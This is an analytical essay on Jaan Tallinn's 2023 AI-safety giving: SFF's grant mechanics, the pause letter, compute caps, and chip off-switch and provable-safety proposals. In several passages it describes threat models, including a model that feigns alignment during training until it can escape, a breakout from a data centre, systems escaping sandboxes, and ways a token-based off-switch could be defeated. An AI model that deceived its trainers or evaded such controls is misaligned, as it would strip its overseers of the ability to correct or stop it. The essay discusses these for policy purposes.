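# Jaan Tallinn's 2023 funding priorities: AI governance, advocacy and alignment research

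## What Tallinn published about his 2023 giving, and how the money was allocated

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who funds work on existential risk, the chance that an event such as losing control of advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. His donations paid for $44 million of grants in 2023. He was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In March 2023 FLI published the pause letter, an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

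Tallinn has also invested in the companies he worries about. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he turned to AI risk after a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the subject. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He backed DeepMind early and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. He later led the first large funding round, of $124 million, for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He hoped to steer these firms towards safety, but said in April 2023 that this plan had failed.

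### The pledge and the 2023 overview

In 2020 Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a page setting out his philanthropic policies and a concrete commitment for the years 2020 to 2024. He measures the commitment in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The unit suits his circumstances, since Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. Each year he owes 20,000 times the lowest price that ether reached in that year. For 2023 the sum is:

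20,000 × $1,190.03 = $23,800,600

Tallinn reported $44 million of endpoint grants, his term for grants that count towards his pledge. Excluding software development and administration, the total was $43.2 million. Both figures are more than 1.8 times the amount he had pledged.

The formula is lenient, because the price on any other day of the year would have produced a larger obligation. Still, $44 million would have covered 20,000 ether at any price up to $2,200. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports $22 million of grants against a commitment of $14.4 million, so by 2023 the commitment had risen by about two-thirds and the grants had doubled. Tallinn also noted in 2021 that $1.9 million had gone to organisations that pass money on to others, and that some of this probably should not count. An endpoint grant is therefore meant to be money that has reached whoever will spend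 it.

Tallinn reported his 2023 giving on 20 May 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. The post consists of two sentences and a link to his own website, which lists the grants by date. Because the list could not be sorted by size, a reader posted the ten largest grants below the post.

In the overview, Tallinn did not explain any grant, group the grants by purpose or compare them with what he had said he wanted to fund. His only substantive remark was in the comments. In 2024, after the money had gone out, he told a reader there that the top priority should be to quickly slow down what he called "the extinction race".

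### Where he gave his reasons

The reasoning has to come from elsewhere, and the dates matter, since Tallinn changed his mind about at least one large question during these years. The main sources, in order:

- 2018: *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a public conversation in San Francisco at a conference of the effective altruism movement, about his views on AI and the kinds of organisation he preferred to support.
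- November 2020: Kahn's profile in Fortune.
- 2021: *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, a call for applications with a link to a statement of his priorities.
- Before 30 January 2023, the deadline of the year's first grant round: a statement of priorities from the round's largest funder, linked from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*.
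- 28 April 2023: the interview with Semafor, in which he called for a government cap on the computing power used to train new models.
- Before 27 June 2023, the deadline of the second round: priorities statements from Tallinn and from FLI, linked from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023).
- May 2024: the overview and his comment beneath it.
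- 2024: an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. The two men discuss Sora, a video generator that OpenAI first showed in February 2024, which rules out a recording in 2023.
- 2026: a further Manifold interview, in which Tallinn looks back on why the pause letter asked for six months.

Only the two sets of priorities and the Semafor interview date from 2023. Tallinn may well have held some of his later views by then, but the later interviews cannot establish that he did.

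### The S-process

Tallinn delegated much of the choice of grants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications before donors decide what to pay. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn's donations. Tallinn and FLI funded both of its 2023 rounds, and six evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, assessed the applications in each.

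The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains how SFF allocates money using the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each Recommender states how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. This marginal value function normally slopes downwards, because an organisation spends its first money on its most useful work. Software then takes the Recommenders in turn, letting each direct some money to whatever they value most at that point.

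An invented case makes the mechanics easier to follow. Suppose that two Recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $400,000 to distribute among a policy group, a research laboratory and a forecasting site. They score each successive $100,000 as follows. (The slices are coarse to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: policy group | 10 | 6 | 2 |
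| Anna: laboratory | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Anna: forecasting site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: policy group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben: forecasting site | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Anna goes first and gives $100,000 to the policy group, which she scores at 10. Ben then gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which he scores at 8. On her second turn, Anna scores another $100,000 at 6 for the policy group and 4 for the laboratory, so she chooses the policy group. On his, Ben scores a second $100,000 for the laboratory at 5 and a first $100,000 for the forecasting site at 6, so he chooses the site. The policy group ends with $200,000, and the other two with $100,000 each.

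Anna saw no value in the forecasting site, but it still received funding. If the software had averaged the two sets of scores, the site's first slice would have scored 3, behind the policy group's second slice at 3.5, and the site would have received nothing. SFF designed the system to favour applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. A Recommender who objects to a grant can ask SFF to mark it publicly with an asterisk, but nobody did so in either round of 2023.

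The first run is provisional. The Recommenders meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their figures until the end of the last meeting. Even a small revision can change where money goes. If Anna persuaded Ben to lower his figure for the forecasting site from 6 to 4, his last $100,000 would go to the laboratory.

### Where a funder's views enter

Tallinn's published priorities could influence the outcome before anyone had scored an application. SFF gives its funders' priorities a "guiding role", but it leaves its evaluators free to support applicants outside them and says that they sometimes will. Applicants could also read the priorities, and presumably some used them to decide whether to apply.

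He also chose how far to trust each Recommender. Funders draw value curves of their own, which express how much they want to defer to one Recommender or another as the sums grow. If we reduce those curves to fixed shares, the invented round comes out differently under each split:

| Money directed by Anna and by Ben | Policy group | Laboratory | Forecasting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 and $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
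| $300,000 and $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 and $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

In the second row, the order of turns is Anna, Ben, Anna, Anna. In the third, it is Anna, Ben, Ben, Ben. If a funder moves $100,000 from Ben to Anna, the forecasting site loses its whole grant, even though the funder has expressed no opinion of forecasting. The word "simulation" refers to the way funders and Recommenders can try out many such divisions of trust and see what each would produce.

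In both 2023 rounds, funders could make final adjustments to the amounts after the software had run. They could also talk to Recommenders as much as they liked, and kept the right to make grants not endorsed through the process.

A grant from one of these rounds is therefore only indirect evidence of what Tallinn thought of the recipient. It shows that at least one Recommender valued the work, that Tallinn gave that person's judgement some weight, and that he did not remove the grant. The published amounts may also differ from what he gave. For the first round, SFF announced a single figure per recipient, although there were two funders. It listed $3,247,000 for the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, whereas the reader's top ten, drawn from Tallinn's own list, has $1,846,000. FLI presumably paid the difference. SFF also cautioned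 that some recommended grants might never happen for logistical reasons.

### Lightspeed Grants, speculation grants and direct gifts

Lightspeed Grants was a separate round in the summer of 2023, with Tallinn as its main funder. Oliver Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) describes it as a kind of spin-off from SFF, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Individuals and charities could request between $5,000 and $5 million, using a form meant to take no more than two hours. Habryka promised most applicants an answer within 60 days and offered a 14-day route for urgent cases. About five evaluators, chosen in collaboration with the funders, judged the applications, and none served in the SFF rounds before or after.

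The Lightspeed software handled overlaps differently from SFF's. It first let each evaluator spend a budget as if there were no other evaluators. Where several had paid for the same dollar of an applicant's funding, it refunded the surplus. For example, if four evaluators each gave $1,000 to one project, the project kept $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The process repeated until the refunds were close to zero.

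Habryka announced a budget of $5 million for Lightspeed Grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) reported recommendations of $9.62 million when it published its second round. The two programmes had similar pools of applicants, so SFF waited for the Lightspeed amounts and used them in its own calculation to avoid paying twice for the same work. At Tallinn's request, SFF also included those amounts in its announcement, so adding the Lightspeed figure to SFF's headline total for that round counts it twice. The format was expensive to run. According to a reply in the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again*, the five evaluators received $20,000 each and the round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time.

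Speculation grants are for applicants who cannot wait for a round to finish. SFF gives each speculation grantor a budget, and any grantor can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. An earlier SFF notice, *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, put their number at about 20 and their combined budget at about $10 million. In the first 2023 round, a grantor could approve at most $200,000 for an applicant. The grant is an advance on the round's later decision. If the round recommends more than the organisation has already received, SFF recommends paying the difference, and otherwise the organisation keeps what it has.

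The later round also determines how much each grantor can give next. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, updated February 2025) gives the example of a grantor, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to one organisation. The Recommenders later judge that grant to be worth as much as 33,000 of the most valuable dollars in the round. Tallinn sets the total available for refilling budgets, which in this example results in a multiplier of three. Alice therefore gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for her next grants.

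A reader of the earlier notice objected that if a grant's score cannot fall below zero, a grantor loses no more by funding something harmful than by funding something useless. The grantor would then have a reason to gamble on a project with a 10% chance of great success, even if it is likely to do damage overall. The objection has some force in a field where donors often do not know whether an action does more good than harm, which Tallinn calls sign uncertainty. SFF's 2025 description caps the score and does not mention negative scores. A badly rated grant does hurt the grantor's reputation, which somewhat discourages such gambles.

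Tallinn also gave money directly, awarding $1 million on his own decision to the physicist Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the second round had finished. The S-process later recommended $223,000 for the group, but the $1 million award stood. Because it did not depend on a Recommender's judgement, this gift is better evidence of Tallinn's own preferences than an ordinary grant from the round. The second round was the first in which SFF accepted applications from companies, for grants that gave the donor no ownership stake. FLI took no part in those grants, and SFF expected most or all of the money to come from Tallinn through a sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp.

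## Why Tallinn put slowing AI development first

Tallinn argued for funding work on existential risk before he argued for slowing AI. In a statement of priorities that predates the 2023 grant rounds, he used a standard effective altruist test, which compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. He argued that existential risk is important almost by definition, because every other charitable cause assumes that humanity will go on existing. He considered it tractable because relatively few institutions produce most scientific and technological progress, which makes them easier to influence than the sources of a diffuse problem such as global warming. He also thought it was neglected, because it still received a disproportionately small share of resources after a decade of growth.

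This case helps a donor choose which problem to work on, but offers little guidance on what to fund. Someone who accepts all of it could fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or a campaign to stop companies training any new systems. In 2018 Tallinn justified ranking AI above engineered pathogens by arguing that people can use intelligence to control a pathogen, but perhaps not an AI. That argument does not settle whether to fund research or a slowdown either.

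The argument that does settle it came later, and he never set it out in one place. Pieced together from his interviews, it runs as follows:

- AI that matches human abilities may be years away.
- Frontier training is reckless, because nobody can guarantee what happens during it.
- Research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable.
- The first task is therefore to buy time by slowing frontier training.

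Tallinn was already warning about frontier training in April 2023. His public remarks about the side effects of safety research date from 2024, so they are weaker evidence of his reasons for the 2023 grants.

### The danger he saw in frontier training

His fullest account from the grant year is The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023), a podcast interview released on 13 April, about a month after GPT-4. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what AI would do for people's daily lives. Tallinn replied that this depended on whether the world could constrain the largest experiments, and that if it could not, "we're just going to die".

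Tallinn's worry starts from how developers build AI. In the 1980s, programmers wrote the rules of expert systems by hand and could read them. Tallinn called the current method "summon and tame": a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, looks at the mind that comes out, and then tries to make it behave. Training selects a model for its behaviour, but many different motives can produce the same behaviour. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them drives that serve it much less well in modern surroundings. He was most afraid that a model would realise it was in training and play along until it could escape. He thought the most obvious threshold to worry about was AI that develops new AI better than any human researcher.

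Tallinn also put numbers on the danger. Each time developers multiply the computing power of their training runs by ten, he estimated, there is a chance of between 1% and 50% of a disaster that ends all life. For a single figure he took the geometric mean:

√(0.01 × 0.50) ≈ 0.07, or 7%

Tenfold increases were then arriving every 6 to 18 months. He thought that five or six more were probably possible, by which point humanity would be more likely dead than not. That last step does not follow from his own 7%. If every increase carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of disaster over *n* increases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

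| Risk per tenfold increase | Disaster within five | Disaster within six |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 7% | 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 97% | 98% |

At a 7% risk per tenfold increase, it takes ten increases for the total risk to pass 50%. Six would be enough only if each carried a risk of about 11%. The error barely affects his conclusion, because six increases at 7% would still carry a one-in-three chance of extinction, which would be reason enough to stop. A bigger problem is that he didn't explain how he arrived at a range whose top is fifty times its bottom. Companies have since trained far more capable models without a catastrophe. This is evidence against the top of the range but only weak evidence against the middle, because the chance of surviving three tenfold increases is one in eight at 50% and four in five at 7%.

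Even among people who worry about AI, Tallinn is a pessimist. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Two months later, on Manifold, Tallinn put the odds of doom at about 80% if he gave up working on the problem.

In the spring of 2024, Tallinn gave a more specific reason on Manifold for calling frontier experiments "completely reckless". He said that the vast quantities of data a model learns from during months of pre-training include a great deal about computer security. GPT-4 was able to help him configure his firewall. He also knew of no guarantee that passages in the data would not prompt a model to simulate an agent that wants to break out of the data centre. Hsu, the host, doubted that AI was close to having such a motive. Tallinn answered that a user can already ask a model to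 play a character with that goal, and that only a lack of skill stops the character from achieving it.

Tallinn admitted that the breakout scenario was speculation. The disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. A developer can reply that the lack of a safety guarantee does not make a disaster likely, and that few new technologies come with one. Tallinn did not demand zero risk, and told Labenz that a comet might end their call, but he objected to companies gambling with everyone's lives when they understood so little of what they were making. By April 2026 he could point to several AI systems that had escaped sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. That strengthens his point about skill, although he did not say that any of them had escaped during pre-training.

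### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that the pause letter began with an FLI call on 21 March 2023. Journalists, public intellectuals and people inside the AI labs had all expressed concern, and FLI wanted each of them to know that the others were worried too. Lab leaders had spoken of a need for care and coordination but had never said when, and Tallinn summed up the letter's response as "how about now?" He signed the letter, which drew tens of thousands of signatures within days. FLI's earlier open letters had drawn about a thousand at most.

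The letter called for a pause on frontier AI experiments, but not on other AI research, smaller models or new uses of existing models. It called on governments to impose the pause if the labs would not agree to one. Tallinn stressed in 2024 that the letter had not sought to halt AI as a whole. He had expected GPT-4-class systems to keep improving during a pause, perhaps enough to disrupt whole professions.

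The drafters added and removed the six-month figure several times. In April 2023 Tallinn explained that a six-month pause would give people confidence that a pause was possible at all. He said a failed call would also be more informative, because nobody could say that a shorter pause would have worked. In 2026 he told Manifold that the letter was partly meant to make it obvious that no pause is feasible without government intervention. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one makes the letter sound more like a planned demonstration than his 2023 remarks suggest. In April 2023 he still gave double-digit odds both to a pause and to no pause.

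He was less clear about what would end a pause. Six months would give society some experience with machines that could pass for human in conversation. Researchers could use the time to work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and on tests to run at each stage of training. When Labenz pressed him on what would make him comfortable with training the next generation, Tallinn said it depended on how much risk people were willing to accept, and named no threshold.

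The labs did not pause. Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

In May 2023 Tallinn also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose board he was on by that December, according to SCAI. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures, and someone could sign it and still favour more research and oppose any pause, so it is good evidence of what Tallinn feared but not of whether he wanted to slow AI development. He went much further in October 2025, when he signed an FLI statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that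 it is safe.

### How close human-level AI was

In 2023 Tallinn was less certain about timing than his language about death suggests. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the current approach would more likely than not lead to the danger he feared, but that progress might level off until someone found a new approach. It was Hsu who, in 2024, described AI as years rather than decades away, and he presented this as a view the two men shared. Tallinn did not dispute it, though he agreed that models still lacked long-term planning.

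He still called his timelines "quite uncertain" beneath *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, which he posted in April 2025. A year later he said "years, not decades", but added that he was not 90% sure of any such claim. He deferred for detail to *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress that he had helped fund.

If human-level AI had been decades away, the case for buying time first would have been weak, because researchers would have had the time anyway and campaigners would have used up political support on a distant threat. Semafor's reporter raised a similar doubt in 2023, writing that it was "hardly a guarantee" that large language models would lead to a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. Progress since then has strengthened Tallinn's case. Most of the systems of 2026 would have looked unlikely to someone who thought in 2023 that progress was about to stall. In the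 February 2026 survey, the median date by which the 59 respondents gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, though they were attending a meeting on existential risk and so were probably more inclined than most to expect it soon.

### Why research came second

In 2020 Tallinn saw little conflict between making AI safer and making it better. He had given Faculty, a London AI company, cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 at the time of the gifts, for work on problems such as bias and lack of transparency. He told Kahn that transparency was useful in medicine and might also make it much safer to deploy something smarter than people. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, called safety versus performance a false choice, since cars had become both safer and faster.

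By 2024 Tallinn had come to see that link as a problem. He told Manifold that safety research was "a double-edged sword" because developers immediately used almost every advance to make models more capable. Someone who understands a model better can make it stronger, or get the same performance from less computing power. Hsu agreed and suggested that if the world's best mathematicians all took up interpretability, models might improve ten times faster.

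Neither man gave an example, and even if they are right about the side effects, the research may be worth it. Tallinn described Anthropic's argument in 2023 as being that some abilities appear only in the most advanced models, so researchers who work on older ones will miss the problems that matter. He called this a genuine dilemma, since each new model also brings its own risk of catastrophe. Spending levels also favour research. In 2026 he and Hsu put spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $1 trillion a year and spending on safety at less than $1 billion. A safety grant adds little to AI development on that scale, and nobody else may fund the safety work. But a single idea that makes training cheaper can affect all of the infrastructure spending, whatever the idea cost to produce.

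The claim that safety research is double-edged is therefore a better argument for choosing research carefully than for giving it up. Tallinn was already choosing carefully in 2023, when he praised Conjecture, a company he had invested in, for combining weaker models into more predictable systems instead of training the most powerful ones. A pause would not remove the side effects of safety research. Tallinn expected a pause to push developers to get more out of their existing models, and safety research would help them do that.

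Sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether a project will help or harm, makes the choice harder. Suppose a research project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one unit and a 40% chance of raising it by one. Its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units. A project with half the effect but a 90% chance of lowering the risk has an expected benefit of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4 units, twice as much. A donor who looked only at the size of the possible effect would pick the wrong project. Tallinn said in 2025 that sign uncertainty came up regularly in SFF's debates over grants.

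In a comment beneath the 2023 overview, Tallinn, who posts as jaan, wrote that quickly slowing the "extinction race" came first. He was answering a reader who had asked which branches of rationality he was most optimistic about, and who had suggested that people moving into policy work should read fiction about rational thinking. Tallinn replied that a successful slowdown would leave time for "more deliberate interventions", and that the reader's idea sounded like one of the rare ones he was confident would do more good than harm. His point was mainly about order, since slower work is useful only if there is time for it. He did not say that efforts to slow AI are themselves certain to do more good than harm.

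At about the same time, he told Manifold that after more than a decade of supporting safety research, he was switching to what he called more direct action, including legislation. He was still "in the midst" of that change in the spring of 2024. He had publicly called for a slowdown about a year before he described the new strategy.

### Whether a pause could hold

Tallinn accepts that a slowdown could do harm if only the careful developers took part. In 2026 he told Manifold that if one company slows down alone, the race carries on without it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety. According to Tallinn, that plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had joined the race. This objection defeats the case for a pause by one company, but it has less force against a pause that binds them all, which is what the letter proposed.

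The main difficulty is then enforcement. Tallinn's answer in 2023 drew on his earlier point about tractability, that only a few institutions matter. Training a frontier model took so much computing power that he counted only three organisations in the first rank: OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google together with DeepMind. He compared training to enriching uranium, which is expensive and hard to hide, and the spread of finished models to the spread of nuclear material, which is much harder to control. He therefore wanted governments to act at the training stage, and told Semafor that they should cap the computing power used there.

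The reporter thought regulation would fail because someone might soon be able to build killer robots with just a laptop. Tallinn partly agreed. He expected at least ten organisations to be able to train a successor to GPT-4 within two years, and he expected destroying the world to get easier as chips became cheaper. Theft of a finished model would also become a serious threat during a pause. But he still thought that without a pause, a big lab would cause the disaster first, because training in a large data centre is far easier than spreading the work over many small computers. If he was right about that, a cap would delay the disaster even if it could not hold for ever.

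In 2023 he argued that China was not racing as hard as the American labs were racing each other, and that its government was unlikely to let a company release something uncontrollable. He did not expect this to hold for long, and said international agreements would become more and more important after two years or so. By 2026 he counted the Chinese government among the four players that mattered, and admitted that he could not tell what lay behind its reasonable public statements.

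The labs have given some support to going slower. Tallinn told Manifold that Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. He also welcomed Anthropic's decision that spring to hold back its Mythos model as the first serious case of a company resisting the pressure to release everything quickly. These are better signs than he had in 2023, when the labs' silence about dates helped prompt the letter. But holding back a finished model does not address the danger he saw in training it. His work with legislators had also made little progress under the current US administration, and he was turning to building public demand for rules.

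### His investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI if he fears it. One answer, which he gave Semafor in 2023, was that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He was investing his own money, so he could support founders who wanted to turn down a profitable but dangerous contract, whereas a venture capitalist has to answer to clients. He kept his stakes small to avoid speeding the companies up. He still had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start, because a lab focused on safety also added a competitor, which he called "proliferation".

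The hope that Tallinn could influence Anthropic has faded. He was an observer on its board in 2023 but had not wanted a seat, because he saw a conflict with his work at FLI. He told Manifold in 2024 that demanding that Amodei stop would not work. Two years later he said that individual stakeholders had less and less say as the company grew, and that he had played no direct part in the decision to hold back Mythos.

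In an online exchange in 2025, Tallinn defended his AI investments mainly on financial grounds. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture capital would have paid for Anthropic from the beginning without him. He also argued that investing in AI and spending the returns on safety works as a kind of insurance, because his giving grows with his wealth and the world needs that giving most if AI advances quickly.

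The strongest part of this defence is the claim that Anthropic would have found the money anyway, which a critic in the same exchange largely accepted. But the critic argued that an investment can also help a company by signalling approval of its existence and by making the investor more reluctant to criticise it in public. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on decision theory, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly for these reasons. Tallinn agreed that the signal had given him pause, and that the names of safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He still did not think the world would obviously be better had he declined. His sharp criticism of the labs in April 2023 suggests that owning shares did not silence him, although nobody can know what he would have said without them.

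He also accepted the criticism as fair if one judges a policy by what happens when many similar people adopt it. One investor's refusal may change nothing, since another will take their place, but if every investor worried about AI refused, a new lab might find it harder to present itself as the safe one.

Tallinn conceded that the insurance has another flaw, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. He wrote that his policy "does not work too well" if AI advances very fast, because the decisive period could pass before he can turn his stake into grants. By his own account, his giving matters most in that situation.

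## The AI restrictions and safety research he wanted funded

A donor worried about advanced AI can pay for governance research, advocacy or alignment research. Governance researchers work out what the rules should be. In 2023, for example, the research centre GovAI published an early and thorough case for regulating frontier AI, which also covered the downsides. It also studied "know-your-customer" rules, which would require companies that rent out computing power to check who is using it. Advocates try to get rules adopted. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes how FLI helped Costa Rica's government prepare a conference that produced a joint Latin American position supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI also gave input to the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety, which the UK hosted for 28 countries.

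Alignment research works on the AI system itself, and either it or governance can succeed without the other. A government could halt a training run even if nobody understood the model, and a lab could make its models more reliable with no law in force.

Testing models for dangerous abilities is harder to classify because the results can be used for alignment, governance or advocacy. In April 2023 Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he was interested in the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. A test does not make a model safer by itself, but a lab that finds its model can copy itself to another computer might retrain it. A regulator might use the same result to refuse a licence, and a campaigner might use it to alarm a minister. By 2024 Tallinn had heard the complaint that labs use tests to look responsible, or "safety washing", but he still thought it better to have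 them.

Tallinn did not divide his own giving this way. The "direct action" he described to Manifold in 2024 included support both for groups working on mathematically provable safety and for groups pushing for legislation.

### The limit he wanted in 2023

Tallinn's clearest request during the grant year was for a cap on the computing power used in training. According to Chace in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, he hoped in the spring of 2023 that the US government would make all AI labs register within months, and then forbid any model that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. He also admitted wanting a pause longer than six months, and perhaps an indefinite one.

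The cap was stricter than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments that FLI published three weeks after the pause letter, cites an estimate that GPT-4 took 7,000% more compute than GPT-3, or 71 times as much. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so for GPT-4 the sum is:

71 × 3.1 × 10²³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

Tallinn's limit was less than half of that. The pause letter would have let labs train models as powerful as GPT-4, but this cap would have ruled out training a second GPT-4 in the same way.

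A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Labenz mentioned a recent result in which researchers halved the compute for a training run by starting with a small model and enlarging it during training. With that saving, a model that needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would need 0.9 × 10²⁵ and become legal. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to limit models to the same abilities. Countries could also ignore the cap, and Tallinn accepted that military action against a state or organisation building the wrong kind of AI lab might one day be necessary.

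### Six measures on his priorities page

The priorities page on Tallinn's website once listed six measures: data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and global off-switches. The earliest dated source for the full list is his Manifold interview in spring 2024, when he described the six as "currently there". SFF's announcements for both 2023 rounds link to statements of his priorities but do not reproduce them. In 2025 he said the page was more than a year old, so it could date from 2023 or early 2024. The list is therefore good evidence of what he wanted in 2024, but it may not match what applicants read in 2023.

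He described each measure in a sentence or two and said little about enforcement, so readers have to infer the likely loopholes from what each rule would require.

*Data-centre certification* would require companies to train frontier AI only in data centres certified to have certain fixed properties, ideally enforced by hardware. The rule would bind the operators of the centres and, through them, the labs. It needs a threshold for which training runs count as frontier. A lab could avoid the rule by splitting a run between sites so that each part falls below the threshold, or by training in a country that does not certify. According to FLI's brief, Chinese companies had already avoided US chip controls by leasing compute from cloud providers.

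*Speed limits.* Tallinn worried that AI could run a million times faster than people, who would then seem as slow to it as plants do to us. At that speed, a year of human thought takes about 32 seconds. A limit would apply whenever a company ran a finished model, whatever the task. A company could get around it by running more copies. Tallinn pointed out in 2023 that training costs so much more than use that a lab with a newly trained model can afford to run a great many copies of it. A thousand copies at the legal speed could do a lot, though not everything that one very fast copy could, because some work has to happen in sequence.

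*Liability laws* would take effect after harm had occurred. Tallinn wanted them to pass responsibility back to whoever could most easily have fixed the problem, which might be the developer of a model or the company that deployed it. A developer could try to avoid liability through a small subsidiary with few assets, or by arguing that the user caused the damage. Liability is also weakest against the disasters that Tallinn fears most. No one could sue after human extinction, and a company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that in court, even if it causes $1 trillion of damage.

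*Labelling requirements.* Tallinn considered this the easiest of the six. Whenever an AI system's output reached the public, companies would have to make sure nobody could mistake it for a person's. Fraudsters would ignore the rule, and anyone can copy a text and leave off the label. Even perfect labels would do almost nothing to slow frontier training.

Tallinn said only that veto committees were a more complicated idea about governance. Presumably a lab would have to bring a planned training run or release to a committee that could stop it. The lab could withhold information from the committee or try to influence who sat on it.

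*Global off-switches* would let people keep some control if things were going badly wrong. They would have to apply to nearly everyone who owns large numbers of AI chips, since a model could keep running on any exempt chips.

### Chips that need permission, and plans that need proofs

Tallinn based his design for the off-switch on an idea from synthetic biology, where scientists can make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. An AI chip could similarly depend on signed tokens, short messages with a digital signature that only the issuer can produce. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the chip, would check the tokens as they arrived and switch off the rest of the chip if they stopped coming.

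He did not say how long a token should last. Suppose each token is valid for an hour and the issuer sends a new one on the hour. If a lab loses control of a model at 14:10 and the issuer stops sending tokens immediately, the chips keep working until 15:00. Five-minute tokens would cut the delay to five minutes at most, but a network fault lasting more than five minutes would also shut down every legitimate user's chips.

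The design is attractive because the chips stop by default. An AI system might defeat an ordinary shutdown command by blocking the message, but if it blocked the tokens it would turn off its own hardware. The scheme would still fail if someone stole the signing key or removed the check from the chip, and older chips would not have the check. That gap would be serious if an escaping agent needed only a few graphics cards' worth of the model, as Tallinn speculated it might. Governments also have reason to hesitate, because whoever issued the tokens could switch off another country's data centres. Tallinn thought the idea "totally implementable", but he called it a high-level sketch and was not sure whether graphics chips had secure enclaves.

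He was also drawn to AI systems that prove their plans safe before they act. His example was David Dalrymple's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of ambitious research. As Tallinn described it, a capable AI would produce a proof of what its plan would do, and a simple program would check the proof. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, discovering that 8,633 is 89 × 97 takes some searching, but confirming it takes only one multiplication. People could trust a short checking program that they understood, even if they did not understand the AI.

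The method can fail if the definition of "safe" leaves something out. An AI might prove that its plan keeps a chemical plant below a certain temperature and still poison a river, if nobody had thought to include the river. The method also comes too late for the danger that worried Tallinn most, a model breaking out during pre-training, before it has submitted any plan. The token scheme does apply at that stage, and he hoped researchers could also prove limits on what he called "loopiness", the number of steps in a row that a model can carry information forward during training. An agent that can keep track of its situation for only a few steps has little ability to plan an escape.

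These preferences for firmer limits date from 2024 and follow from his complaint that developers turn almost every advance in safety research into better models. A lock on a chip is harder to use that way than an insight into how a model works. In April 2023 he had spoken more warmly of ordinary alignment research. Asked what researchers could do during a pause, he mentioned the researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in interpretability. When Labenz described some new training methods, Tallinn replied that they would not guarantee safety in the long run but might lower the risk enough to allow one more generation of models.

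### How the six compare with FLI's 2023 brief

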